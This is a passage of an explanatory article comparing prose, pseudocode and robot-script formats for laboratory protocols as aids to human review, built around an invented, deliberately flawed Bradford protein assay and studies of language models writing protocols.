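# Structured and machine-readable laboratory protocols as an aid to human review

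## What a protocol reviewer looks for and what a format can change

A laboratory protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment, including the materials and amounts to use, the order of steps, the temperatures and times, and what to measure at the end. Most protocols are ordinary prose, and somebody usually reads one before anyone runs it. In a university group, that reader is a supervisor or a more experienced colleague. Where a robot does the pipetting, it may be the engineer who programs the robot, and at a cloud laboratory (a remote facility that runs customers' experiments on its own automated equipment), it may be a member of staff. Here, a "reviewer" is anyone who approves, corrects or rejects a protocol before it runs, and a "defect" is anything in the protocol that would make the experiment fail, give misleading results or cause harm if someone followed it.

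Experienced readers correct a good deal of bad prose without noticing, but beginners can't. *Biocoder* (Ananthanarayanan and Thies, 2010) describes an undergraduate who read "wash with chilled 70% ethanol" as an instruction to fill the tube and immediately drain it. The method called for shaking the pellet back into suspension, spinning it down again and then draining the tube. A robot would have even more trouble with the instruction because it can't ask a colleague.

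Language models now also write protocols, and their mistakes tend to appear in fluent text. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioPRM* that a plausible procedure can omit a prerequisite, use an unsuitable material or rely on a condition that no earlier step has set up. In *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026), ten AI systems reconstructed ten common DNA- and RNA-sequencing protocols. Of the 100 outputs, 88 lacked information that the systems could have recovered and 77 contained unsupported additions. These counts measure disagreement with one reference version, so some of the disagreements may be harmless. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) traces most of a laboratory-automation agent's errors to assumptions it made when it should have asked the scientist, for instance that a balance did not need zeroing.

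Downstream software won't necessarily stop such a protocol. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, warn that a program that turns flawed prose directly into robot commands may produce valid code for an invalid experiment. The risks King (2026) lists in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* for machines that design and run their own experiments include automated error and scientific reasoning connected directly to dangerous physical actions. According to *PRISM* (2026), evaluation of AI-written protocols still relied mainly on expert review at the start of 2026.

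### A constructed example: the Bradford assay

The Bradford assay measures how much protein a solution contains. A dye turns blue when it binds protein, an instrument measures how much light the blue form absorbs at 595 nm, and the experimenter compares each sample with a standard curve made from solutions of known concentration (standards). The example below is invented and harmless. It uses seven standards and nine samples, each in triplicate, which fill 48 wells of a 96-well plate. Each well gets 5 µL of standard or sample and 250 µL of dye reagent. Two suppliers' manuals, Bio-Rad's *Quick Start Bradford Protein Assay* (2003) and Sigma-Aldrich's *Bradford Reagent* (2021), give the same volumes and wavelength.

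Here is a version with six defects in it:

> Start from nine cell lysates in lysis buffer. Take seven standards of bovine serum albumin in water, at 125, 250, 375, 500, 625, 750 and 1,000 µg/mL. Prepare 10 mL of ready-to-use dye reagent at room temperature. Pipette 5 µL of each standard, and 5 µL of each diluted lysate, into a 96-well plate in triplicate. Add 250 µL of dye reagent to each well and mix on a shaker for 30 seconds. Incubate for 5 at room temperature. Read the absorbance at 450 nm. Work out the sample concentrations from the standard curve and correct for the dilution.

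A biologist reading quickly might well approve it.

### Six kinds of defect

Missing or wrong units are the easiest errors to describe. "Incubate for 5" could mean seconds, minutes or hours. Bio-Rad asks for at least 5 minutes and at most an hour, so only minutes fits. People overlook such errors more than one would expect. Ananthanarayanan and Thies found a 1.5 mL tube written as a 1.5 µL tube in a protocol that an undergraduate class had already used, apparently without anyone reporting it.

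Reviewers also look for quantities that do not add up. For example, a protocol might prepare 10 mL of reagent for 48 wells at 250 µL each. The wells need 12 mL, so the reagent runs out after well 40. Each number looks fine on its own, so to catch the error the reviewer has to remember a figure from one sentence while reading another and do the multiplication.

The "diluted lysate" refers to something never made, because no step dilutes anything. The imaginary writer meant a fivefold dilution. A reference can also have two possible targets. Ananthanarayanan and Thies found a plant-DNA protocol whose sixth step was to "repeat the extraction". In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, the common answer was to go back to step 4, but the protocol's author had meant step 3.

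A wrong but plausible value, such as 450 nm here, is harder to catch because nothing in the text contradicts it. Other plate assays are ordinarily read at 450 nm. Li and colleagues' sample protocol for their own format reads absorbance at that wavelength and then builds a standard curve, much as this one does. Bio-Rad accepts 580 to 610 nm for the Bradford assay. The unbound dye absorbs most strongly at about 470 nm, so a reading at 450 nm would give normal-looking numbers that mostly reflect unbound dye.

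When a protocol omits a step or control, the text contains no wrong word for a reviewer to notice. The correct version of this protocol has a standard at 0 µg/mL instead of the one at 625 µg/mL. The dye alone absorbs a fair amount of light. In Sigma-Aldrich's example data for the test-tube version, the absorbance is 0.433 with no protein and 0.742 at 250 µg/mL, so more than half of the second reading is background. Without a zero standard, the experimenter has no background reading to subtract but can still draw a curve through the raw readings, so the omission could go unnoticed even after the experiment.

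The last problem is missing information about the materials. Suppose the lysis buffer contains 1% Triton X-100, a common detergent. Detergents interfere with the dye, and the fivefold dilution would leave 0.2%, which is above the limits given by Bio-Rad (0.05%) and Sigma-Aldrich (under 0.1%). The reviewer can't work this out from the text alone; they have to know what is in the buffer or ask. *EXACT2* (Soldatova, Nadis and colleagues, 2014) gives a real example, a published instruction to dissolve growth factors in "0.1% BSA solution" without naming the liquid. It also notes that "overnight" means 12 hours in some laboratories and 18 in others. *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences* (Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho, 2018) cites a survey in which 54% of research materials, such as antibodies and cell lines, could not be uniquely identified from the published paper.

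Other classifications of defects include the four families used in LabCompiler, a system by Li and colleagues, and the four categories used in BioPRM, an error-detecting model by Shao and colleagues. The table shows roughly how these correspond to the six kinds.

| Kind of defect | In the Bradford protocol | Nearest LabCompiler family | Nearest BioPRM category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong unit | "Incubate for 5" | Ambiguity | Parameter |
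| Quantities that do not add up | 10 mL of reagent where the plate needs 12 mL | Cross-step inconsistency | Parameter |
| Reference to something never made | "Diluted lysate" | Critical-step deletion | State |
| Wrong but plausible value | 450 nm instead of 595 nm | Parameter or reagent replacement | Parameter |
| Missing step or control | No zero-protein standard | No exact match | No exact match |
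| Unstated fact about a material | Lysis buffer with detergent | Ambiguity | Object |

The gap in the fifth row matters because a method that looks for broken dependencies will tend to overlook a missing control. LabCompiler's deletion family covers operations that a later step depends on, such as stopping a labelling reaction before washing the cells, but no later step depends on a control in that way. Li and colleagues fitted 259 naturally occurring errors, from protocols by student teams in the iGEM synthetic-biology competition, into their four families. But their experts kept only cases with one identifiable main defect and a defensible correction, so the collection is not evidence that the four families cover everything that goes wrong.

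### Counting what a reviewer or a program finds

Suppose an automatic checker issues five warnings about the flawed Bradford protocol. Four identify real defects. The fifth is a false alarm because it flags the lack of a step to zero the plate reader on a blank, which Bio-Rad does not require for microplate readers.

- Recall is the share of real defects found: 4 of 6, or 0.67.
- Precision is the share of warnings that are right: 4 of 5, or 0.80.
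- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67), or about 0.73.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A checker that flagged sixty items to catch all six defects would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. Recall can be calculated only if someone knows all the defects, which is why so many experiments in this field plant errors in good protocols and count how many are found.

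A tool can have a low false-positive rate, the share of correct items it flags, and still have low precision, the share of flagged items that contain an error. When Shao and colleagues tested the general-purpose model GPT-6-luna on single protocol steps, it flagged only 8% of the correct ones. Its precision was 41% because only about one step in ten contained an error, so false alarms outnumbered the errors it caught. When the same model judged whole protocols, it flagged 43% of the correct ones. A reviewer using it would spend much of the day checking protocols that had no errors.

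### From prose to executable languages

Protocol formats range from free prose, which leaves everything to the writer, to executable languages, and each step along the range specifies something the previous one did not. Templates and checklists specify which facts should appear. Giraldo and colleagues reviewed 530 protocols and journals' instructions to authors, and produced a checklist of 17 data elements that a protocol should report, meant for reviewers and editors as well as authors. Pseudocode, as in BioPlanner, specifies the operations and their arguments but is not meant to be run. Executable languages specify everything a machine needs. Autoprotocol, for example, is designed for automated laboratories, while LabOP is intended for both people and machines.

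Robots came early, so the history doesn't follow the order of this range. Adam, a "robot scientist" built for yeast genetics in the 2000s, recorded its hypotheses in formal logic and tested them with its own laboratory robotics, but Ananthanarayanan and Thies observe that its experiment language was not meant to work on any other platform. EXACT is more general. It is an ontology, a vocabulary with formally defined terms and relations, for laboratory actions such as "store". *Combining ontologies and workflows to design formal protocols for biological laboratories* attaches EXACT's definitions to workflow diagrams. BioCoder followed in 2010 as a C++ library. Its creators coded 66 protocols in it, and the software translated the code back into English steps for use at the bench.

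Soldatova and colleagues read hundreds of protocols for EXACT2, the 2014 revision, and found fewer than 100 distinct actions, which suggests that a closed list of actions may be practical. More recent languages include XDL for chemical synthesis (2020), LabOP (2023) and BPL (2026).

### How a format might help, and how it might hurt

A format can make missing information visible. In EXACT2, the action "store" requires a temperature, a period, a condition, a piece of equipment and the thing to store, and software built on it would prompt the writer for anything missing. Temperature is optional for "filter". If a format required units, "incubate for 5" would show up as incomplete, and if it required compositions, there would be an obvious blank beside the lysis buffer. But the wavelength field would contain 450 nm and look complete. Someone also has to decide which information is compulsory.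 *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* reports that when the developers of another protocol ontology consulted specialists, the specialists disagreed about this and about how finely to describe steps.

A format can also let software do some of the checking. Ananthanarayanan and Thies wrote a program that tracks the volume in every container and reports any attempt to overfill one or to draw more than it holds. The same arithmetic would catch the missing 2 mL of dye reagent. The best catch was an error in both their own code and their test users' code, where later instructions acted on an empty tube because the coded protocol still pointed to the old tube after an optional transfer. A formal language can therefore introduce errors that no prose protocol could contain.

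The third possible benefit is a fixed order. If every step lists its volume, duration and temperature in the same place, the reviewer can check one thing at a time down the page. The evidence for this is slight. Experts, in most cases the original authors, compared BioCoder's output with the source for seven protocols and judged every one complete and faithful, and the head of one laboratory said the new version "reads crisper and easier". But they read English that the software had generated rather than the code itself, and the study did not measure how many errors they would have caught in either version.

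A drawback of structured formats is their length. BioCoder takes 46 lines to describe half of a yeast protocol, while EXACT takes 704 for the same half, partly because it spells out preparations that BioCoder combines into a single instruction. Even in BioCoder, about 62% of instructions declare materials or mark new steps rather than describe laboratory actions. A reviewer is presumably more likely to overlook a wrong wavelength on line 500 than in a paragraph of eight sentences.

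The other drawback is unfamiliar notation. Two final-year biology students who already knew some C had an hour and a half of training in BioCoder and an hour of practice. They then needed between 70 minutes and two hours to code each protocol. One typed 20 µL instead of 50 µL and 2 minutes instead of 5, and in his second protocol he wrote a centrifugation step as a comment, which an automated platform would have skipped. Reading code should be easier than writing it, so these times probably overstate the burden on a reviewer, but the study did not test reading.

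## Protocols written as pseudocode

A protocol in pseudocode looks like a short computer program. It lists named actions with their details in brackets, so "spin at 4 degrees for 30 minutes" might become `spin(temperature="4 C", time="30 min")`. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) adopted this format to test language models. A correct protocol can take one line or several paragraphs, and a tiny change in the instructions can ruin the experiment, so counting the words that a model's protocol shares with a published one is a poor test of whether it would work. If the model has to build its protocol from a list of permitted actions, a program can mark the answer almost like a multiple-choice test.

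### From a published protocol to pseudocode

The BioProt collection contains 100 protocols from protocols.io, a website where scientists share methods, which then held more than 9,000 public protocols. The team excluded protocols that contained tables or unreadable images, had fewer than three steps, or were too poorly written for a person to repeat accurately. BioProt is therefore weak evidence on how pseudocode copes with badly written protocols, which are the ones reviewers would most like help with.

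For each protocol, GPT-4 declared a set of pseudofunctions, which are named laboratory actions with arguments for the details. It then rewrote the steps using only those pseudofunctions. The average protocol needed about 10 pseudofunctions and 17 lines of pseudocode. A program returned an error message if the result was not valid Python, declared no functions, had functions without arguments, or contained numbers without units. It also rejected comments, on the grounds that function names should be self-explanatory. Finally, the team asked GPT-4 to check its own output for errors and omissions.

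One published example shows which details survive the conversion to pseudocode. The protocol concentrates DNA or RNA by adding salt and ethanol, freezing the mixture and spinning it. The original calls for two to three volumes of 100% ethanol, but the pseudocode specifies only 2 volumes of ethanol, because GPT-4's pseudofunction `add_ethanol` has no slot for the strength. The original also calls for freezing the mixture "overnight in -20", with no unit. The pseudocode has `temperature=-20`, so a check designed to catch the missing unit failed to do so. At the end, the original has the dried pellet dissolved in water, while the pseudocode uses TE buffer, which a commenter recommends in a note. The pseudocode also calls the material `pellet_a`, although the line above calls it `pellet`. An undefined name would normally cause an error in Python, but these names are quoted text, and Python accepts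 any quoted text.

None of this would necessarily stop an experienced biologist. But O'Donoghue and colleagues used this version as the reference answer for scoring models, so it had presumably passed their manual review.

### What the manual review found

In that review, a laboratory scientist compared the pseudocode with the original line by line and corrected it where necessary. The scientist also checked that the original made sense and that its title and description were enough for a competent colleague to attempt the experiment.

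| Result for the 100 protocols | Number |
|---|---|
| No edits needed | 59 |
| One to three lines edited | 24 |
| More than three lines edited | 17 |
| Average line edits per edited file | 11.8 |

GPT-4's translation was usually fine but occasionally needed something close to a rewrite, a difference the average in the last row doesn't show. The 41 edited files had about 484 edits between them (41 × 11.8). The 24 lightly edited files account for between 24 and 72 of those, which leaves 412 to 460 for the other 17, or roughly 24 to 27 edits each. The mean length over the whole set was only 17.2 lines, so either those 17 protocols were much longer than average, or the scientist added many lines or also corrected the function definitions.

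A reviewer checking many such translations has some reason to relax after several clean files, but the next one may be among the 17%.

Missing units were the most common error, even though the error loop was supposed to reject them. O'Donoghue and colleagues judged that most of these missing units would not stop a competent scientist. The more damaging errors were usually omissions of other kinds. Sometimes GPT-4 dropped details needed to carry out a step, typically where the original protocol explained at length how to handle a sample, and sometimes it did not explain what a material such as a buffer contained. The error loop had no test for either problem. It accepted functions with missing arguments because nothing in the code records how many arguments a function should have.

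### The Bradford assay as pseudocode

Here is the flawed Bradford protocol from the previous section, rewritten in BioPlanner's style. `None` is Python's word for an empty value.

```
take_samples(sample="cell lysate", count=9, buffer="lysis buffer")
take_standards(protein="BSA", solvent="water", ug_per_mL=[125, 250, 375, 500, 625, 750, 1000])
prepare_reagent(reagent="dye reagent", volume="10 mL", temperature="room temperature")
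pipette(source="standards", target="plate", volume="5 uL", replicates=3)
pipette(source="diluted lysate", target="plate", volume="5 uL", replicates=3)
add_reagent(reagent="dye reagent", target="each well", volume="250 uL")
shake(target="plate", time="30 s")
incubate(target="plate", time=5, temperature="room temperature")
read_absorbance(target="plate", wavelength="450 nm")
calculate_concentration(method="standard curve", dilution_factor=None)
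```

| Defect | What the reviewer sees | Visible as an empty or odd argument? |
|---|---|---|
| "Incubate for 5" | `time=5`, where the line above has `"30 s"` | Yes |
| Lysate that nobody diluted | `dilution_factor=None` in the last line | Yes, if the function has that slot |
| Lysis buffer with detergent | `buffer="lysis buffer"` | Only if the function also asks for the composition |
| 10 mL of dye where the plate needs 12 mL | Two ordinary volumes, three lines apart | No |
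| 450 nm instead of 595 nm | A number with a correct unit | No |
| No zero-protein standard | A tidy list of seven concentrations | No |

Only two of the six defects become fairly obvious. One of them, the missing unit, is also the one a program could most easily find without a reviewer. However, a crude check for bare numbers would wrongly flag `count=9` and `replicates=3`, which need no units.

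The example works only if whoever translated the protocol left its gaps unfilled, and a language model might fill them. If an error message flags a number without a unit, the model can most easily pass the check by supplying one, and the reviewer then sees `time="5 min"` with no sign that the original was incomplete. The guess is right in this case, but it might be wrong for a less familiar assay, and the reviewer would no longer have the missing unit as a clue. This is an inference from how the loop works, since the study did not count such repairs.

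A system can be designed to show where a protocol is missing information. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory whose software turned "Medium is changed every other day" into separate operations to remove the old medium, add new medium and return the dish to the incubator. The source gave no volume for the transfer, and the software left the volume empty (null). A person must approve the system's protocols before laboratory use, and an empty volume alerts that person to the missing information much better than a plausible number would.

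### Scoring a protocol as a sequence of actions

In BioPlanner's main test, a model receives a protocol's title, a short description and the permitted pseudofunctions, and must write the whole protocol. The scoring program first compares the functions the model used with those in the reference. It calculates precision and recall for function calls, not for defects, and counts repeated calls separately.

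The program scores the order using the Levenshtein distance, which here is the smallest number of function calls that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the model's sequence into the reference sequence. Dividing this by the number of calls in the reference gives the normalised distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and can exceed 1 if the model writes far too many calls.

The ethanol example works well as an illustration. The reference has eight calls:

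1. Add salt
2. Add ethanol
3. Mix
4. Freeze
5. Spin
6. Remove the liquid
7. Dry the pellet
8. Dissolve the pellet

The model's version has twelve calls because, after removing the liquid, it adds ethanol again, mixes, spins and removes the liquid a second time. Deleting those four calls gives the reference, so the distance is 4 and the normalised distance is 4/8, or 0.5. Recall is 8/8 and precision is 8/12. Yet the extra calls describe an ethanol wash, which is a normal part of this method in many laboratories.

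Suppose a model wrote the eight reference calls but swapped "spin" and "remove the liquid". The experimenter would pour away most of the DNA before it had collected at the bottom of the tube. Two substitutions repair the sequence, so the normalised distance is 2/8, or 0.25, which is a better score than the harmless wash received. If the model got every action right but gave the freezing temperature as +20 °C instead of −20 °C, the distance would still be zero.

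BioPlanner scores the arguments separately. It checks their names, then compares their values using BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, and a language model trained on scientific text, which estimates how similar the values are in meaning. These measures suit phrases better than numbers, because "450 nm" and "595 nm" are different wavelengths but very similar as text.

The 2023 study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now of historical interest only. With the functions listed in their original order, GPT-4 had a normalised distance of about 0.40 and GPT-3.5 about 0.50. Shuffling the list raised these to 0.72 and 0.95, so part of the models' apparent planning ability came from the order of the list. Both models chose roughly the right functions, with precision and recall around 90%, but GPT-4 was better at arranging them.

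O'Donoghue and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a judge. They showed it the description, the reference and a model's attempt, and asked which pseudocode matched the description better. GPT-4 preferred the model's attempt in 36% to 44% of comparisons, depending on which model had written it and how, so it picked out the reference only slightly more often than chance. The researchers could not tell whether the attempts were mostly correct or GPT-4 was unable to recognise the incorrect ones. Only the second explanation would count against using GPT-4 as an automatic second reader.

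### Fixed actions and structured components

GPT-4 generated new pseudofunctions for every protocol, so the same action could have several names. When models were tested on picking the right functions from a mixed list, they could lose marks for choosing `MixSubstance` instead of `Mix`. *ProtoMed-LLM* (Yi, Lim and Yoon, 2024) replaced the changing lists with a fixed list of 14 laboratory actions, such as "Transfer", "Centrifuge" and "Dilute", plus three labels for text that matches no action. It also enlarged the dataset to 300 protocols.

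A fixed vocabulary should also help reviewers, who would otherwise have to learn new function names for each protocol. But 14 actions is few compared with the nearly 100 that Soldatova and colleagues found when they built EXACT2. The larger problem is that models could still choose the arguments for each action. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a precise definition of an action also has to cover its arguments. For example, a reviewer can see a gap where a volume is missing only if "Transfer" always has a slot for volume.

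They also warn that people may not consider a protocol good even if it scores high on the automatic measures. They instead had another language model, Llama-3, grade the pseudocode against a version written by GPT-4, though they admit that version may be incorrect.

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SciRecipe, a dataset based on about 12,000 protocols from 27 areas of biology. Each step in the dataset has one action, a list of objects and a list of parameters. The researchers used it to train a model called Thoth, which plans the steps in this form and then writes them out in ordinary sentences. A program rejects the model's answer unless at least 95% of the terms in each structured step appear in the matching sentence.

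That pairing is attractive for human review because the reviewer could read sentences while software checked the fields, with some assurance that both described the same experiment. However, the program looks for the structured terms in the sentence, so it would not detect an extra instruction that appears only in the sentence.

The SCORE method multiplies a mark for the number of steps by a mark for their content. The content mark gives credit for the right order, matching objects and matching parameters. For order, the strict rule gives full credit if one sequence contains all the steps of the other in the same order, and none otherwise. If the reference steps are harvest, lyse (break the cells open), centrifuge and quantify, a model that leaves out "centrifuge" gets full credit for order, but one that centrifuges before lysing gets none. A softer version gives both answers 0.75.

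This score penalises dangerous swaps more than BioPlanner's distance does, but it is lenient about omissions and wrong values. In a ten-step protocol, one missing step lowers the step-count mark by about 3%. One completely wrong parameter, with everything else correct, lowers the content mark by 0.05 out of a possible 2.5, or 2%. A Bradford protocol that specified a reading at 450 nm would therefore keep at least 98% of its marks. Sun and colleagues defend this tolerance by arguing that researchers may accept small errors of detail if the experimental logic is sound. That may be reasonable when training a model, where partial credit helps it to learn, but it is a poor basis for approving a protocol, because one small error can ruin the experiment.

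The scores also depend on style. On a benchmark built like SciRecipe, Thoth averaged 52 out of 100, compared with 48 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 33 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored especially low on matching the number of steps, with 19 to Thoth's 53. Sun and colleagues report that reasoning models often write overly complex protocols, which may partly explain the gap, but a longer protocol can still be correct. Thoth had also been trained on this format and scoring rule.

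Dividing steps into components lets software locate errors as well as compare protocols. Shao and colleagues trained their error detector partly on SciRecipe. Its F1 was 85% for wrong actions, 72% for wrong objects, 66% for wrong parameters and 60% for missing prerequisites, such as a step that uses a material nobody has prepared. It found only 49% of the missing prerequisites. The test errors were mostly single errors planted in protocols of at most seven steps. The differences between error types are still informative, because a wrong action is often apparent from the step itself, but finding a missing prerequisite requires reading the rest of the protocol.

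### How later models do

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but the newer tests use different tasks and scoring, so their results can't be compared with BioPlanner's. Qiu and colleagues compared their planning system with a simpler one that retrieves relevant literature and writes from it. Across 47 tasks and four language models, expert-reviewed quality scores were 14.5% to 20.9% higher with the planning system. It organises operations, recipes and timings into a structured plan before writing any prose, which probably helped. But it also selects sources differently and runs rule-based checks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the structure.

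Some generated protocols now work at the bench. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that 96.6% of the robot workflows from a system called ProtoPilot passed checks of syntax, parameters and export to the robot's software. In laboratory tests, ProtoPilot's protocols produced 15 of 16 intended mutants of two genes. In another experiment, two stages of assembling DNA from short pieces failed, and the assembly succeeded only after the system revised the protocol.

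Adapting a protocol to a new purpose remains difficult for language models. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real work. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% of the available marks, and eight other models scored between 34% and 47%. The tasks were deliberately hard, a language model did the marking, and no human experts took the test, so a low score doesn't show that a scientist would have done better. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), where models design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, the best model averaged below 50 out of 100. Its most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives, a flaw that could occur even in a pseudocode protocol with every argument filled in correctly.

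### From scoring models to helping reviewers

BioPlanner was designed for automatic scoring, not to test whether people review protocols better in pseudocode. It did not time reviewers, plant errors for them to find or compare pseudocode with prose.

The manual review comes closest, but the scientist had the original protocol alongside and was looking for differences. Someone reviewing a new protocol written by an AI system often has no trusted original and has to judge whether the instructions themselves are right. The published figures also don't show how many errors the scientist missed. The leftover `temperature=-20` and `pellet_a` suggest that there were some, although the scientist may have seen these and considered them harmless.

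The evidence that biologists can understand pseudocode is slightly better. An undergraduate in biomedical sciences, with internet access and unlimited time, predicted the next function correctly in 55% of 32 attempts, about the same as GPT-4's 57%. This test involved only one student and did not measure whether the student could notice a bad step. In another test, a biologist followed pseudocode that GPT-4 had written for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol, and the bacteria survived.

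The code for that experiment shows why a reviewer should be cautious about the format. One line adds `0.5` of `"glycerol"` to a tube, and only a comment beside it explains that this means 0.5 mL of 50% glycerol. The function had no parameter for the concentration or the unit. BioPlanner's error loop rejects comments. If this line had gone through it, the unit check might have restored the "mL", but the concentration would still have been missing.

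Pseudocode is therefore most defensible in review as a companion to the prose. It can draw attention to blanks and inconsistent names if the functions have the right slots and the translator does not fill them by guessing. Reviewers still need the prose because the most damaging errors in BioProt were details that GPT-4 had left out, and someone who reads only the pseudocode cannot know that the original included them. O'Donoghue and colleagues also hope that pseudofunctions will help software detect protocols for hazardous substances, but they did not test this.

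## Autoprotocol and scripts for laboratory robots

A biologist can work from pseudocode that leaves out the well numbers, but a robot needs an exact container, well, volume and duration for every action. Autoprotocol is a format for specifying these details in JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs names with values. Instead of typing the JSON themselves, authors can write a short program with Autoprotocol's Python library, which generates it.

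An Autoprotocol file has two main parts. The "refs" section lists every container and what happens to it after the run. The "instructions" section lists the operations, with each quantity written as a number, a colon and a unit, such as "1000:g" for centrifuge force or "1:minute" for a duration.

### One step of the Bradford assay

Here is the reading step from the flawed Bradford protocol, cut down to the three wells of the first standard:

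```json
{
  "refs": {
    "assay_plate": {
      "new": "96-flat",
      "discard": true
    }
  },
  "instructions": [
    {
      "op": "absorbance",
      "object": "assay_plate",
      "wells": ["A1", "A2", "A3"],
      "wavelength": "450:nanometer",
      "num_flashes": 25,
      "dataref": "bradford_reading"
    }
  ]
}
```

A reviewer would read it like this:

- `new`: the run uses a fresh, flat-bottomed plate with 96 wells.
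- `discard`: the laboratory throws the plate away afterwards. The author has to choose between this and a storage condition, and the library reports an error if they choose neither.
- `op` and `object`: the operation is an absorbance reading on the plate declared above.
- `wells`: the reader measures A1, A2 and A3. The full protocol would list all 48 wells.
- `wavelength`: 450 nm, the wrong value carried over from the prose.
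- `num_flashes`: the plate reader flashes its lamp 25 times.
- `dataref`: the name of the resulting dataset.

The `discard` line is easy to overlook, but it means the plate is thrown away after the run. Someone who then notices that the wavelength was wrong can't read the plate again.

Other steps would expose some of the defects. "Incubate for 5" would fail if the author supplied the time through Autoprotocol's harness, the part of the library that passes a user's inputs to a protocol script, because the harness accepts a time only as a number with a unit. The incubation also needs a location from a fixed list that includes `ambient`, `warm_37`, `cold_4` and `cold_20`. These names are easy to misread, since `cold_4` is a refrigerator at 4 °C but `cold_20` is a freezer at −20 °C.

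The missing dilution is less certain to be noticed. The author has to name a source well for each 5 µL of "diluted lysate", but no well contains any. A careful author would notice the problem, but a careless one would name the well of original lysate instead. The protocol would then no longer include the word "diluted", which was the reviewer's only clue.

The volume of dye can be lost in a similar way. The `dispense` instruction, which adds a reagent to whole columns of a plate, can identify the reagent by name alone. It then has no field for how much reagent is ready, so the original figure of 10 mL, which was too little, is lost. This also removes the defect if the laboratory has plenty of dye; otherwise, the dye might still run out.

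An author can attach properties to a container, such as the contents of a buffer, but doesn't have to. As in the pseudocode, nothing shows that the zero standard is missing.

### Defaults and added steps

If the Python script doesn't specify the number of flashes for the reading step, the library writes in 25, and the reviewer can't tell this default from a deliberate choice. That is harmless here, but in another of Autoprotocol's examples, a script moves 50 µL into a plate and then heats the plate in a thermocycler, a machine that takes samples through set temperatures. The JSON gives the volume in the thermocycler as 10 µL because the script did not override the default.

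A default can also change the experiment. One example sets a plate to spin "outward" for 20 minutes. By default, the library adds two spin directions, clockwise and anticlockwise, and the centrifuge runs for the full duration in each. The plate therefore spins for 40 minutes, although the only duration in the file is 20 minutes.

Some settings may not appear in the JSON. If the author does not specify how long a plate should settle before a reading, or the temperature at which a machine heat-seals it, the laboratory uses its own values. These may well be better than a biologist's choices, since the laboratory knows its own equipment. But a reviewer who approves the file has not seen them, and another laboratory could run the same file differently.

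An Autoprotocol file also does not show how long a sample waits between instructions. After an incubation, the sample returns to the "ambient" environment until the next instruction that uses it. The laboratory may also run instructions in a different order from the list, provided that each still comes after the steps it depends on. Timing matters for the Bradford assay because Bio-Rad allows no more than an hour between adding the dye and reading the plate. An author can add a time constraint to enforce this limit, but the constraint identifies instructions by their position in the list, counting from zero. To check it, the reviewer has to count down the list to find which steps are numbers 1 and 4.

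By default, the harness also adds steps to put a seal or lid on every uncovered container going into storage. It fills in missing inputs with defaults from the protocol's settings, where these exist. It treats any non-empty text as "yes" for a yes-or-no input, so a user who typed "false" in quotation marks would get "yes".

Whether a reviewer can see these additions depends on which document they read. The table assumes that the author accepted every default.

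| Detail | In the Python script | In the JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 25 flashes per well | No | Yes |
| Seal on a stored plate | No | Yes |
| Settling time before a reading | No | No |
| Temperature of the heat sealer | No | No |
| Wait after an incubation | No | No |

The JSON is the better document to approve, because it contains everything in the script's output and some things that the author may not know about. The harness also has an option for a physical rehearsal, which fills the starting wells with orange dye and replaces the reagents with water. The rehearsal will not run if any container is already in the laboratory's inventory, so that nobody adds dye to real samples. A rehearsal of the Bradford assay could show a column that the robot had missed.

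### The length of 48 wells

The instruction "pipette 5 µL of each into a 96-well plate in triplicate" takes one line of prose, but Autoprotocol needs a separate transfer for each of the 48 wells, with a source, a destination and a volume. In the layout used in the library's documentation, each transfer takes five lines, for a total of 240. Adding the dye takes only 24 lines, because `dispense` works by column and the 48 wells fill six columns, each needing a four-line entry. The reading step lists the 48 wells, one to a line. Three sentences of prose therefore become 312 lines, not counting the containers, shaking or incubation.

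This calculation uses the older `pipette` instruction, which is still in the documentation's opening example. According to Autoprotocol's *Changelog*, version 5.0.0 replaced it in 2018 with `liquid_handle`, which can also specify flow rates and the pipette's physical movements, so a current file is probably longer.

The instructions also address wells in two different ways. The transfer instructions number the wells along the rows from zero, so B4 becomes `my_plate/15`, while the reading instruction uses names such as A1. A reviewer checking whether the plate reader measures the wells that the robot filled has to convert 48 addresses from one form to the other.

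Bartley, Beal and colleagues, who developed the later language LabOP, make the best-known criticism of this style in *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (2023). They argue that such detail "often obscures understanding" and ties a protocol to one laboratory, and that naming every location makes protocols "extremely large". They had a reason to dwell on the faults because they were presenting a replacement, but two of them worked at Strateos, which ran Autoprotocol laboratories. Their claim that Autoprotocol can address only one location at a time is a little too strong, because `dispense` fills whole columns and the library can also transfer liquid to eight wells at once. They didn't test how well people understood either language.

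The library's documentation gives some informal evidence that errors go uncorrected in this format. One example describes a quantitative PCR, which copies DNA repeatedly and measures the amount by fluorescence. The description specifies a reading at 60 °C, but the code takes it at 95 °C, when the DNA strands have separated and the dye gives almost no signal. In another example, the default droplet of 25 nanolitres appears in the JSON as 25 microlitres, a thousand times too large. In a third, the requested mixing frequency is 60 hertz, but the JSON shows 2.

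All of these values have correct units. The same documentation is also missing a few commas, errors that any JSON parser would reject immediately. These mistakes don't show that Autoprotocol is worse than prose, because prose protocols contain similar ones and nobody was reviewing the examples before a real experiment.

### A script for an Opentrons robot

Opentrons makes pipetting robots that people program in Python. A script can do the Bradford pipetting in three lines, once earlier lines have defined the equipment and a list called `solutions` with the seven standards and nine lysates:

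```python
for i, solution in enumerate(solutions):
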